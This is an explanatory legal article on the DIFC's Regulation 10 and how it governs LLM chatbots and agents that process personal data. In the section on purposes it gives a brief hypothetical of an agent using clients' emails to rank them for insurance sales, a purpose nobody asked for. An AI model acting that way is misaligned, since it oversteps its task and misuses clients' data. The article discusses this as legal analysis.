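# DIFC Regulation 10 and its application to generative AI and large language models

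## What is Regulation 10, and what did its authors say about generative AI?

Regulation 10 is a data protection rule for artificial intelligence (AI) and other systems that work with some autonomy. It applies in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and took effect on 1 September 2023. It does not cover systems that handle no personal data.

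Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, code or other content. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Most of today's chatbots run on one. Regulation 10 has no separate chapter on either, but the officials who proposed it said in print that they had both in mind, at a time when few regulators had written about them.

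### The DIFC and its data protection law

A 2004 federal law exempts financial free zones from the UAE's civil and commercial laws and lets them write their own. DIFC took many of its principles from English common law and has its own courts, according to its July 2024 overview of its data protection regime.

Three DIFC bodies come up repeatedly below. The DIFC Authority proposes the zone's laws and regulations. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates banks, asset managers and other financial firms in the zone. The Commissioner of Data Protection supervises and enforces the data protection law, and can audit, investigate, inspect and issue directions. The President of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner for up to five years, after consulting the DIFC Authority's board.

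The DIFC passed its first data protection law in 2004 and replaced it in 2007. The current law, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the DP Law), came into effect on 1 July 2020. Its drafters borrowed from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, including vocabulary, and from California's consumer privacy act. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The regulator's web page, DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection*, lists photos, biometric data and IP addresses among its examples. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If a bank pastes client letters into a chatbot to summarise them, the bank is normally the controller, and a vendor that runs the chatbot on the bank's instructions is normally the processor.

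Regulation 10 belongs to the Data Protection Regulations, the secondary rules that fill in the detail of the DP Law.

### The consultation paper of April 2023

The DIFC Authority, not the Commissioner, proposed Regulation 10 in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, in Consultation Paper No. 2, *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023). Comments were due to Jacques Visser, the Authority's Chief Legal Officer, by 17 May. The paper was not mainly about AI. One of its three draft regulations covered personal data that a departing tenant leaves in an office, and another covered online marketing. The third was Regulation 10, titled "Personal Data Processed Through Digital Enablement Technology Systems".

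The Authority made its case for Regulation 10 in nine short paragraphs. It began by saying that platforms built on AI use "exponentially more" personal data than any earlier technology, but gave no figures. It described these systems as increasingly "generative", built to produce audio, code, images and text in bulk, and said they learn how to process personal data from instructions and patterns. The Authority expected real benefits, including greater transparency and a better quality of life, but it also called the technology "potentially extremely dangerous". It was worried about unwanted bias, "controversial political or financial implications", and output that harms a person by creating impressions of them or steering actions.

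The Authority wrote that generative, machine-learning and large language model systems were "still a vastly unknown quantity", but that the ability to direct how they process personal data, and so reduce the risk, was not. A regulator that does not understand a technology can still impose duties it does understand, such as notifying people and processing their data fairly and lawfully. The Authority therefore chose to start with basic technical, organisational and ethical duties for controllers and processors, and to go further only once it understood the systems better. It put "regulating" in quotation marks, which suggests it considered this a modest step.

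It also compared the plan with approaches in other jurisdictions. Many were drafting principles, and some were regulating "the content and composition of algorithms themselves". The DIFC would take "a small but important first step" by using the DP Law to set boundaries for controllers and processors. These included clear and prompt notice to people, encouragement to use recognised codes or standards, and "human-centric standards for algorithm development". The last is hard to reconcile with the decision not to regulate algorithms themselves, because it is hard to hold developers to standards for building an algorithm without considering what it contains.

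The approach has merit because duties about notice and lawful use do not become outdated when the technology changes, and a small regulator can enforce them without being able to inspect a neural network. However, the Authority lists more dangers than its remedy covers. A chatbot may give bad financial advice or a slanted account of an election without using anyone's personal data, in which case data protection law does not apply.

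In one passage that comes close to how people use LLMs, the Authority wanted human intervention when "input queries" might lead a system to share personal data with government authorities. Article 28 of the DP Law governs such sharing. The Authority left other specifics for later, suggesting guidance made up of use cases and case studies that further regulation could build on.

The paper put six questions on Regulation 10 to the public, numbers 9 to 14:

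- whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point for "regulating" these systems;
- whether the approach would reduce the risk of harm to the people whose data the systems process;
- whether it would help designers build in controls by design and default, while leaving them room to innovate;
- what other approaches respondents would suggest;
- whether there should be a common set of international principles, and which body should agree them;
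- what else the regulations or the guidance should address.

None of the six mentions generative AI or LLMs, although they were a large part of the reason for asking.

In Pinsent Masons' *DIFC data protection regulations set for AI update*, the law firm's Ross McAlister said the draft's principles closely resembled those the UK government was then proposing for its existing regulators to apply. The EU, by contrast, was working on an AI Act that would sort systems by level of risk. McAlister found it unusual that, where processing might result in unjust bias, the DIFC draft would require a business to show affected parties evidence of any algorithm that causes the system itself to seek human intervention. Under the UK plans, as McAlister read them, the individual would have to request human intervention.

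### Enactment, and what the regulator has said since

The final text took effect on 1 September 2023, with "digital enablement technology systems" in the title replaced by "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". The old phrase could have covered almost any software, while the new one depends on how far a system acts without human direction. The definition of a "System" still includes generative technology, according to *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023), a note published that month by the law firm Clyde & Co. The firm also confirmed that the DIFC had kept its original approach of setting boundaries for organisations that deploy, operate or provide AI, to the extent that they process personal data, rather than trying to regulate the content of algorithms directly.

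In a press release of 7 September 2023, DIFC (2023) called Regulation 10 the first enacted rule in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia on processing personal data through AI or "generative, machine learning technology". It said the regulation would create a "plug and play space" where developers could apply whichever of the many published sets of AI principles fitted best, and DIFC officials have used that phrase ever since. DIFC also promised guidance "in due course" and said the Commissioner's Office was considering a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where developers, users and regulators could test use cases together.

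The release quoted Visser, this time as Commissioner of Data Protection, as saying that an "outcomes-based approach" to applying the DP Law offered "a more collaborative, transparent way" of creating safe and innovative autonomous systems. The DIFC's own text around the quotation mentions generative AI, but the quotation does not. Visser has spoken for both the Commissioner's office and the DIFC Authority, and only the title given with the name shows which. When the Authority proposed amendments to Regulation 10 in June 2026, Visser spoke again as its Chief Legal Officer, telling Gulf News in *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* that the framework had to stay "practical, clear and able to respond" to the way people use the technology.

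Lori Baker, then the DIFC's Director of Data Protection, gave the fullest account of "plug and play" in DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), which entered Regulation 10 for an innovation prize. She wrote that any template principles or frameworks "can form the basis of generative technology development", within reason and subject to consultation if the Commissioner asks for it. So a company building a chatbot could design it to an established set of principles from another government or an international body, without waiting for the DIFC to write its own. This is convenient for a multinational, which probably follows such a framework already, but "within reason" is too vague for a firm to be sure in advance that its choice will pass.

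Baker also pointed to a clause of the DP Law that had seen little use before Regulation 10. Under Article 29(1)(h)(ix), if a controller's technology does not let people exercise their data protection rights, the controller must give them sufficient notice of this and satisfy itself that they understand the impact. An advisory committee, with members from other privacy regulators and from professional bodies, would recommend improvements to the regulation and its guidance. The award entry is advocacy, and Baker's claim that Regulation 10 is "the first of its kind" goes further than the regional claim in the press release.

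Later DIFC statements have added little on generative AI. When the DIFC joined an international forum on cross-border privacy rules in December 2025, *DIFC Solidifies Dubai's Position as a Global Hub for Digital Economy* (Dubai Media Office) repeated the 2023 "plug and play" passage almost word for word.

Other privacy regulators addressed generative AI in specific terms much sooner. In October 2023, seven weeks after Regulation 10 took effect, members of their worldwide network, the Global Privacy Assembly, adopted its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). The resolution covers problems that the DIFC Authority had not raised in April: the indiscriminate collection of personal data from public sources, false statements about people ("hallucinations"), and attacks that extract personal data from a trained model. The DIFC belongs to the Assembly but did not sponsor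 or co-sponsor the resolution. That does not necessarily mean it disagreed, since most members do not sponsor any given text, but the DIFC Authority did co-sponsor the Assembly's *Resolution on the Creation of a GPA Library of Member Guidance* (2023) at the same meeting.

The DIFC took part in the Assembly's September 2025 meeting in Seoul, where members passed a resolution on using personal data to train and fine-tune AI models and committed to coordinating enforcement, particularly on generative AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025), the public documents record only one abstention, by the US Federal Trade Commission. The DIFC had expected to host the 2026 meeting in Dubai, but the meeting was held in Brussels in November. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports that members adopted resolutions there on subjects including the use of AI with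 children's data in education.

The DIFC signed one international text on generative AI, though it does not concern language models. The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor published on 23 February 2026, covers AI systems that make realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. The signatories expect developers and users of such systems to build in safeguards against misuse, be open about what the systems can do, remove harmful content quickly on request, and give children extra protection. The statement creates no new legal duties. Baker, by then Vice President for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance, formally signed on behalf of the DIFC Authority, not the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone signed through its own Commissioner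 of Data Protection. The difference may only reflect the name under which the DIFC belongs to the Assembly.

There appears to be no official DIFC guidance devoted to generative AI. The Commissioner's web page has sections on Regulation 10, breach reporting, data exports and other topics, but none on chatbots or language models. Baker's award entry refers to guidance and frequently asked questions on Regulation 10 as a whole, so the DIFC at least partly kept its 2023 promise. But in *AI Regulation in the DIFC*, published in January 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still expected further guidance on high-risk AI "in due course", the same words the DIFC had used more than two years earlier.

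### How many DIFC firms use generative AI

Many of the financial firms that the DFSA authorises use AI, and the number is growing quickly. In June 2025 the DFSA ran its second survey of AI use among these firms, and 661 replied, a response rate of 88%. It published the results that November in its *Artificial Intelligence Survey 2025* (DFSA, 2025). The survey defines generative AI as deep learning models that produce new material, such as writing, pictures or computer code, in response to an input.

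| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 544 | 661 |
| Firms using any AI | 177 (33%) | 345 (52%) |
| Firms using generative AI | 119 (22%) | 317 (48%) |

The DFSA reported a 166% rise in the number of firms using generative AI, partly because more firms responded to its survey in 2025. The share of respondents using it slightly more than doubled in a single year. By 2025, about nine in ten of the firms that used any AI used generative AI, so for most of these firms a question about AI under Regulation 10 is likely to involve generative AI.

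The DFSA classed 79% of use cases as internal operations, such as human resources, legal work and finance, or internal controls, such as audit and compliance. It reported customer-facing uses at 109 firms in its text but 146 in its chart. Using AI internally does not exempt a firm from data protection law, because human resources files contain a lot of personal data and employees have the same claim to protection as clients.

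The survey is a limited measure of Regulation 10's reach. It had no question about whether the AI handled personal data, and it covered only DFSA-authorised firms (roughly 750, judging by the response rate) in a zone with more than 8,000 registered companies. The figures are also well over a year old, and 60% of respondents expected to use more AI within twelve months.

The DFSA also asked firms what made it hard to govern AI. In 2024 the most common answer was a lack of knowledge and expertise. In 2025 it was a lack of regulatory guidance, which 255 firms cited. Of the 661 firms, 526 wanted the DFSA to clarify how existing regulations apply to AI. The DFSA is their financial regulator and does not enforce Regulation 10, but a firm with a chatbot and client files must also satisfy the Commissioner.

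## When does a chatbot fall under Regulation 10, and who answers for it?

Regulation 10 applies only to a "System", which DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) define as a machine-based system that works "in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner", can process personal data, and generates output from that processing. Either people or the system itself may define the purposes of the processing. Every chatbot is machine-based and produces output, so whether it is a System depends on whether it works at least semi-autonomously and can process personal data.

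### What counts as a System

The Regulations do not define autonomy. According to the guidance notes (official footnotes printed with Regulation 10), the drafters meant to exclude systems with no autonomy at all, "whose operation is deterministically controlled by humans". The DP Law already had provisions on automated processing, so the drafters saw no need to cover it again. They adapted their definition of a system from guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and from the EU's draft AI Act.

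When a client presses 2 for "balance" in a bank's menu bot, the bot looks up the account and displays the figure. It handles personal data and generates output, but it is not a System because a programmer decided in advance what every button does. An LLM chatbot is a System because nobody writes its replies in advance. This is true even if engineers make the LLM what they would call deterministic, so that it gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. The exclusion in the notes concerns control by humans, and no person chose the repeated answer. If the bank adds an LLM to the menu bot just to match typed questions to buttons, the bot is probably a System too, since "semi-autonomous" has no stated minimum.

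An internal drafting assistant is also a System, because the definition does not depend on who sees the output. The clearest case is an agent, an LLM that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out.

A System need only be *able* to process personal data, so almost any general-purpose LLM meets this part of the definition. A firm that forbids staff to type client names into its assistant still has a System, because the assistant would process a name if someone typed one. The duty to give notice and the rule on purposes apply only where someone uses the System to process personal data, but that happens as soon as one employee ignores the policy.

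### Deployers, Operators and Providers

DIFC Authority's *Consultation Paper No. 2* (2023) referred only to controllers and processors. The new roles arrived with the final text, according to Pinsent Masons' *DIFC sets out AI requirements in updated data protection regulations*:

- A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, in order to make it available to Operators or Deployers.
- A Deployer is anyone under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit the System operates, or who receives the benefit of its operation or output. It need not run or host the System, or decide why the System processes personal data.
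- An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises the System for a Deployer, on the Deployer's direction. It need not have any control over how the System processes personal data.

Regulation 10.3.4 treats a Deployer as a controller (or joint controller) and an Operator as a processor (or sub-processor). A Provider that does not operate anything gets neither status under this rule, but it can still be a controller in the ordinary way if it decides why and how to use personal data. In its 2024 award entry, DIFC referred to a "Provider in its capacity as a Controller". The June 2026 proposals do not change this division of responsibility, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*.

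The drafters explained in the notes that "controller" and "processor" were not enough because, with an autonomous system, there may be nobody who, strictly speaking, determines the purposes of processing as a controller does. Without a new rule, a firm could argue that it had no controller's duties because the system had determined those purposes. Regulation 10 therefore holds the person who authorises the System or benefits from it accountable. The drafters adapted the term "Deployer" from the draft EU AI Act and from the concept of a "user" in the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measures on generative AI services. The words "generative AI" appear in Regulation 10 and its notes only in the title of that Chinese draft.

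The drafters also compared a System to an employee. In their view, a System that works under a firm's authority and for its benefit is in a "substantially similar" position to a member of staff, so the firm should be liable for what the System does, as it may be for what an employee does. The firm must therefore keep the System within limits set by people, much as it trains staff to follow its privacy policies. The comparison works well for liability, because a bank whose clerk sends a client's file to the wrong person cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the clerk. It works less well for supervision, because a clerk works for one bank and can explain a decision when asked, while a hosted LLM may serve thousands of firms, and its vendor can change how it behaves without asking them.

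### A wealth manager's chatbot

Suppose a wealth manager incorporated in the DIFC offers its clients a chatbot that answers questions about their portfolios. The firm wrote the chatbot's instructions and web page, but the LLM runs on a foreign vendor's servers. When a client types a question, the firm's software sends it to the vendor with the relevant account details, and the vendor's model returns a reply.

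The wealth manager is the Deployer, because the chatbot operates under its authority and for its benefit. The vendor is a Provider, because it developed the model to sell access to it. It is probably also an Operator, because it runs the model for the firm and responds to the firm's requests. The chatbot cannot work without the model, so an objection that the System is the whole chatbot and the vendor runs only one component would be weak. An objection that the vendor offers every customer the same service and takes direction from none would also be weak, because the definition of an Operator disregards how much control the vendor has over the processing. If the vendor also used the conversations for its own purposes, it would take on a controller's duties for that use.

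If the wealth manager instead downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained LLM, and runs them on its own computers, it is still the Deployer. The company that trained the model is still a Provider, but it no longer operates or supervises anything, so there is no Operator. If the wealth manager rents the computers from a cloud company that had no part in developing the System, the cloud company is not an Operator either, because only a Provider can be one. The cloud company may still be a processor under the ordinary definition in the DP Law.

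Supplying a System makes a company a Provider, and only running or supervising it for a Deployer makes the company an Operator. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, says that a third-party vendor supplying an AI system "would be the operator". That is about right for the hosted chatbot but wrong for the downloaded model. A firm using a downloaded model could rely on the guide and wrongly believe that it had a processor sharing its duties.

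Even with a hosted model, the labels "Deployer" and "Operator" leave some doubt about who must do what. Regulation 10.2.2 places the duties of notice and evidence on "a Deployer or an Operator", which Mayer Brown reads as both. *DIFC Addresses Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Data Processing Through New Amendments*, an early commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, puts most of the obligations on Deployers. As the regulation is worded, either party could perform the duties. A sensible contract would say who performs each one and have the wealth manager give the notice, since it owns the page that clients see.

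In their notes, the drafters suggested that Deployers and Operators would buy only from developers that could give them "contractual comfort" about a System's design. A large bank may get such a promise from a vendor it pays, but a firm that downloads free model weights under a standard licence usually gets no warranty.

### Who "receives the benefit"?

The second half of the definition of a Deployer covers anyone who receives the benefit of a System's output. Read literally, this includes the wealth manager's clients, who receive answers about their money. DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the DP Law does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a private individual is probably exempt. A corporate client has no such exemption, and neither does a fund that receives a memo its law firm drafted with an LLM, perhaps without the fund's knowledge. On the literal reading,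 both would be controllers of whatever personal data went into the output.

The drafters probably did not intend this. Their notes justifying the rule describe the Deployer as the one who benefits from the System *and* under whose authority it operates, while the definition uses "or". Reading "benefit" to include payment would also make every commercial Operator a Deployer, since customers pay vendors to run their models, and the distinction between the two would disappear. "Benefit" must therefore mean something narrower, such as using the output in one's own business. The status of the fund with the memo is still unclear on that reading, and a line of guidance would settle it.

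### Vendors outside the DIFC

Regulation 10 binds only those to whom the DP Law applies. The wealth manager is incorporated in the DIFC, so the law covers it wherever its data is processed. Whether the law covers the foreign vendor depends on Article 6(3), which the DIFC amended with effect from 15 July 2025.

Before then, the law applied to an outside company only if its processing in the DIFC was part of a stable arrangement and was more than occasional. Under Article 6(3)(c), processing took place in the DIFC when the means or personnel for it were physically there. A vendor with its servers in Virginia and no staff in Dubai could therefore argue that it did no processing in the DIFC. In the FAQs, which still carry the old wording, the Commissioner takes a wider view, applying the law to processing that results from an ongoing or contractual engagement with a DIFC firm, and warns that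 the outside company may face fines or claims.

The amendment removed the words about occasional processing and the test of physical location. It also named sub-processors, which matters if the wealth manager buys its chatbot from a software company that sends the prompts to a model vendor. Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* concludes that even a one-off contract may now be a stable arrangement. The law firm gives the example of a vendor outside the DIFC whose contract with a buyer inside it leads to the collection of personal data there. In the firm's view, a 2024 DIFC court decision about the ride-hailing company Careem, which used pick-up and drop-off points in the zone, also shows how many outside companies the law can reach.

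Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* says the position is not substantively different, and the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation*, calls the changes to scope "clarificatory". DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025) leaves open whether the deletion of Article 6(3)(c) signals a broader idea of processing "in the DIFC". DIFC Authority's *Consultation Paper No. 1* (2025) had proposed covering processing that merely "originates in the DIFC" under stable arrangements. It had also proposed covering any company that offers goods or services to people in the zone or monitors their behaviour there, as EU law does, but the second proposal was not enacted.

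The vendor in the example has therefore lost its best argument, but it may still have a case. Regulation 10 still applies only if somebody processes personal data *in the DIFC*, and the vendor can argue that the wealth manager collects the data there while its own work happens in Virginia. The Commissioner would probably answer that the prompts start in the DIFC and reach Virginia under a standing contract. The company that released the downloaded weights is much safer because it never receives client data.

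### The notice at first use

Regulation 10.2.2 requires a notice when someone first uses or gains access to a System through an application or website that uses it to process personal data. Under paragraph (a), the notice must clearly and explicitly describe any technology in the System that may process personal data without a human initiating, controlling or directing the processing, and any effect on users' data protection rights. A tightly limited chatbot needs a notice too, even though the client starts every exchange by typing, because one of the paragraph's examples is a System restricted to specific human-defined purposes.

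Paragraph (b) requires a "comprehensive, true and plain description" of five further matters. For the wealth manager's chatbot, the notice would open by telling clients that an LLM writes the replies and that no adviser checks them first. It would then cover:

- the purposes people have set, such as answering questions about the client's portfolio and booking meetings;
- the principles and limits within which the chatbot can define further purposes, or a plain statement that it cannot define any;
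- the output and its use, for example that the replies are text and that an adviser may read the transcript before the next meeting;
- the principles behind the design and the safeguards in it, such as software that opens only the file of the client who has logged in;
- any codes or certifications the design follows, such as the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

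The wealth manager knows the first three from its own work. For the last two it depends partly on the vendor, which may publish little about how it trained the model. The notice must be true, and the Commissioner may investigate misleading notices under Regulation 6.2. But the duty to give notice arises at first use, and Regulation 10.2.2 does not expressly require a new notice if the vendor later replaces the model. Under the June 2026 proposals, a firm would describe its privacy-by-design measures instead if there is no finished code for its type of System. Devices would also have to offer the notice through a common means such as a voice assistant.

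The notice goes to *users*, who are not always the people whose data the System handles. With the wealth manager's chatbot, they are mostly the same people. With an internal drafting assistant, the users are employees, but the data belongs to clients who don't use the program. The drafters wrote in their notes that the people affected should know enough to judge the risks and decide whether to object. Regulation 10.2.2 does not achieve this for those clients, who have to rely on the ordinary privacy notices that the DP Law requires.

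### The rule on purposes

Regulation 10.3.2(a) prohibits anyone from using a System commercially to process personal data, or providing one for that use, unless the System is capable of processing the data only for permitted purposes. Permitted purposes are those that humans have defined or approved, and those that the System defines for itself "solely on the basis of human-defined principles" and within human-defined constraints.

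Most chatbots are well outside the second category. The wealth manager's chatbot, for example, answers questions because the firm set it up to do so. An agent might fall within the category, but only if it chooses its own purpose and not just the steps towards one it was given. If an adviser asks an agent to prepare a client's annual review and it searches old emails for the client's retirement plans, it has only chosen how to do what the adviser asked. If it then uses those emails to rank clients by how easily they could be sold an insurance product, which nobody asked for, it has set itself a new purpose.

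The drafters were stricter about such purposes in their notes than in the rule. They wanted an "exhaustive set of detailed principles", defined by people in advance and "hard coded" into the System so that it cannot change them. Mayer Brown presents this stricter standard as part of the rule. Programmers use "hard coded" for values written directly into a program's code, and an LLM has nothing quite like that. Firms and vendors have three main ways to limit what an LLM does.

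Training is the least suitable because it produces no list of principles that anyone could inspect, let alone an exhaustive one. A vendor can train a model to refuse certain uses of personal data, and the model cannot change its own weights during a conversation, but the result is a tendency spread over billions of numbers.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm places ahead of the user's messages, looks more like what the drafters described. People write it in as much detail as they like, and the firm can prevent the model from changing it. But the model may not follow it, and a determined user can sometimes get the model to ignore it.

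Software permissions are hard coded in the ordinary sense. If the program around the model gives it read-only access to one client's file and no means of sending email, no output of the model can change that. But permissions restrict data and actions rather than purposes, so the portfolio data used to answer a client's question could also be used to steer the client towards an expensive fund. Tight permissions combined with a detailed system prompt come closest to what the notes describe. Under these controls, a narrow chatbot can serve few other purposes, but an agent with access to email, files and the web can still serve many.

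The operative text is easier to satisfy than the notes. It requires that humans define the principles and constraints, but does not prescribe how to build them in. The words "hard coded", "exhaustive" and "detailed" appear only in the notes, which are guidance, though a court or the Commissioner might use them to interpret the rule. On the text alone, a system prompt is a human-defined constraint. But the phrase "capable of" concerns what a System could do rather than what it normally does, so an LLM that sometimes ignores its instructions is arguably capable of processing data for purposes outside them.

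That reading would rule out almost every LLM, including the ones that hundreds of DIFC firms already use. It is also less natural than it first seems, because when a client gets the chatbot to do something the firm never intended, a human has still defined the purpose, and Regulation 10.3.2(a) does not specify which human. The firm may have broken other rules, such as those on security, but it has not obviously broken this one. The employee comparison also favours a more forgiving standard, because employers train and supervise their staff but cannot make a breach of policy impossible. A firm that wants to avoid the argument can rely on the words "human-approved" and have its agent get a person's approval before using personal data for any new purpose.

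## What rules govern personal data in training, prompts and outputs?

An LLM can take in personal data during training and from prompts, and it can disclose personal data in its outputs. Regulation 10 has only a few lines on each stage. Most of the detail is in the DP Law, which was enacted before ChatGPT was released.

### Training and fine-tuning

Regulation 10.2.1 applies when someone processes personal data "for use in, or to enable the learning processes of, any System". That covers pre-training, which builds a model from a huge amount of text, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. A Deployer or Operator must follow Article 9 of the DP Law. Controllers and processors already had to, so the rule mainly stops a firm from arguing that the machine did the learning by itself.

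Article 9 of DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2020) lists ten principles. Suppose the wealth manager from the earlier example fine-tunes a model on ten years of client emails to draft replies in the house style. The firm may use the emails only for the purposes it specified when it collected them, or for compatible ones. Its clients wrote to have their money managed, so training a model may not qualify. The firm must also limit the data to what the purpose requires, and a model can learn a house style without names or account numbers. Finally, the data must be accurate, and an email from 2017 may be out of date if it describes a client's appetite for risk before retirement.

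The firm also needs a lawful basis under Article 10, which offers six. Consent is poorly suited to training. Under Article 12, consent is not freely given if the firm makes an account conditional on it and the account does not reasonably require the training. A client can also withdraw consent at any time, and the firm must then stop processing the data as soon as reasonably practicable. Performance of a contract is also a weak basis, because the firm can manage a portfolio without training a model.

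That leaves legitimate interests, which the firm must weigh against the interests and rights of its clients. Article 13 recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests where the processing is necessary and proportionate. A firm therefore has a stronger case for training a model to spot forged payment instructions than for training one to write newsletters.

Some of the emails will mention a client's health or religion, perhaps because the client needs cash for surgery. These are special categories of data, and the firm needs a further justification under Article 11, such as explicit consent. European law has the same difficulty. According to *Mind the gap*, Jameson's October 2026 comparison of UK and EU guidance, no condition in the equivalent European provision applies neatly to model development. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the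 EU's national privacy regulators, has suggested in draft guidelines on web scraping that incidental collection may fall outside the ban on processing such data. This applies if the collection resembles what a search engine does, is unintentional and was hard to foresee, and if the developer takes steps to prevent the data from spreading. The wealth manager could not use that argument even if the DIFC adopted it, because it chose the archive and knows what clients write about.

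The DP Law makes one concession to AI developers. Normally, a firm that loses its basis for processing must delete, anonymise or encrypt the data, or put it beyond further use. Article 22(4)(c) exempts data in a dataset "used to lawfully train or refine an artificial intelligence system", provided that this presents no risk to people's rights. The firm must first carry out an impact assessment. The exemption lets a firm keep a dataset but does not give it a lawful basis for the training. The "no risk" condition is also hard to meet because LLMs sometimes repeat their training text word for word.

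Regulation 10.2.1 should not make the wealth manager answer for how a foreign vendor pre-trained its model, although a literal reading could also cover that. Regulation 10.3.4 treats a Deployer as a controller only for processing *by* the System, and the vendor did the pre-training before there was a System to deploy. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the EDPB has considered whether a deployer can inherit liability from unlawful training, a question the UK regulator did not address. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB expected deployers to make appropriate checks on how the developer had trained a model, unless the model was anonymous. A DIFC firm would be sensible to make the same checks before it signs with a vendor.

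### Prompts and the vendor

Personal data in a prompt is data "for use in" a System, so Article 9 also applies to it. If a client asks about last month's dividends, the wealth manager's software should send the vendor the dividend records but not the client's passport number.

The firm must have a written agreement with any vendor that acts as its processor. Under Article 24, the vendor must promise to follow the firm's documented instructions, keep the data confidential, accept audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It needs the firm's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. If the firm and the vendor start work without an agreement, both are in breach. This is most likely to happen when an employee pastes a client's letter into a personal chatbot account, under consumer terms the firm has not reviewed.

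A vendor that reuses prompts to train its next model does so as a controller, so it needs its own lawful basis. The wealth manager must also be able to justify giving client data to another company for that company's purposes, and must disclose this to clients. Waystone's guide advises firms to disable training on customer data, which is the simplest solution. But a vendor that does not train on prompts may still store them, for example to look for misuse, so the agreement should also set a date for deleting them.

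Sending a prompt to a server abroad is a transfer out of the DIFC. Article 26 permits transfers to places where the Commissioner considers the protection adequate. The list that DIFC printed with the 2023 Regulations includes the UK, every EU country, Japan, Singapore and, within the United States, only California. The Commissioner can add places and keeps the current list online. A vendor based in San Francisco may well run its models in Virginia, so the firm has to ask where its prompts are sent.

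If the data goes to a place that is not on the list, the firm usually signs the Commissioner's standard contractual clauses. Article 27 has a last-resort exception for transfers that do not repeat, but a chatbot transfers data every time a client asks a question. The firm's registration with the Commissioner also names the countries that receive the data, and the firm must update it within thirty days if it starts processing data differently from the way it registered.

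### False statements about real people

The firm must describe the System's output. A warning in the first-use notice that replies may contain mistakes helps it do so, but does not make those mistakes lawful.

Suppose an adviser asks the firm's assistant for background on a prospective client, and it falsely replies that the person was convicted of fraud in 2015. The false claim is still personal data because it relates to an identifiable person, and Article 9 requires personal data to be accurate. DIFC's FAQs list criminal records among the special categories of personal data, so the invented conviction arguably gets the law's strictest protection.

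If the adviser copies the sentence into a client file, the firm can correct the file, and Article 36 generally requires it to notify anyone who received the false version. The model is harder to correct because it may produce the same sentence again. While the firm investigates, Article 35 lets the person demand that the firm restrict its use of the disputed data. With an LLM, the most the firm can do is probably to block questions about that person.

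Regulation 10.3.5 lets people submit a complaint "challenging the outcome" of a System's processing. This right is broader than the older one in Article 38 of the DP Law, which generally gives people a manual review of a decision, but only if the decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or other serious effects. Regulation 10.3.5 has neither limit, so the prospective client could complain about the false conviction even though an adviser read it first and no decision followed.

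The remedy is weaker than the word "challenging" suggests. The complaint goes through the ordinary procedure, which requires facts that point to a breach of the law, and an unflattering but accurate summary would probably not be a breach. The Commissioner may mediate, but according to the FAQs most settlements consist of an apology, a release of information or something similar. A person can also claim compensation in the DIFC Courts. The July 2025 amendments strengthened that option with what Dubai Media Office called a "Private Right of Action".

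### Systems that resemble a person

The first guidance note to Regulation 10 states that a System itself consists of data, such as program code. Under the note, anyone who runs a System that resembles the physical appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person is therefore processing personal data about that person, even if nobody intended the resemblance and the System handles no other personal data.

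If a bank clones its chief executive's voice for a telephone assistant, the recordings behind the clone are personal data whether or not the note applies. The note probably does apply, because a way of speaking is behaviour, even if a voice is not quite "physical appearance". The note makes a difference when a synthetic voice happens to sound like a well-known newsreader whose recordings the bank never used. The bank would then need a lawful basis for the voice, even though it believed it had invented it.

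An avatar raises the same problem more often, because a realistic generated face will look like somebody. The word "identifiable" limits the note to cases where others could recognise a particular person, but the bank cannot find that person in advance and so cannot notify them. The only workable approach is to act when somebody complains, and to change the face if the complaint is fair.

A chatbot that imitates a named banker is the clearest of these cases, because the name identifies the person. The firm is imitating the banker's behaviour whether it fine-tunes a model on the banker's emails or just puts a few of the banker's favourite phrases in a system prompt. If the firm relies on the banker's consent, it must be ready to switch the chatbot off when the banker resigns and withdraws that consent.

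The note is awkward to apply to a general-purpose LLM, which can imitate thousands of famous people on request. The words "to the extent that" allow a narrower reading, in which processing occurs only when the model is actually imitating someone. Otherwise, everyone who ran such a model would be processing data about all of those people all the time, which would be absurd. The drafters' reasoning is also weaker than their conclusion, since code does not become information about a person just because its output sounds like that person. Relying on the output would have been simpler, because a voice or face that people recognise as someone's plainly relates to that person.

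### Does the model itself contain personal data?

European regulators have disagreed over whether the weights of a trained model contain the personal data of people in the training text. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that an LLM stores no personal data, because it holds numerical relationships between fragments of words and no records about people. In its view, people can exercise their rights over what goes into a model and what comes out, but not over the model itself. But in December 2024 the EDPB said that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and that regulators must judge this case by case.

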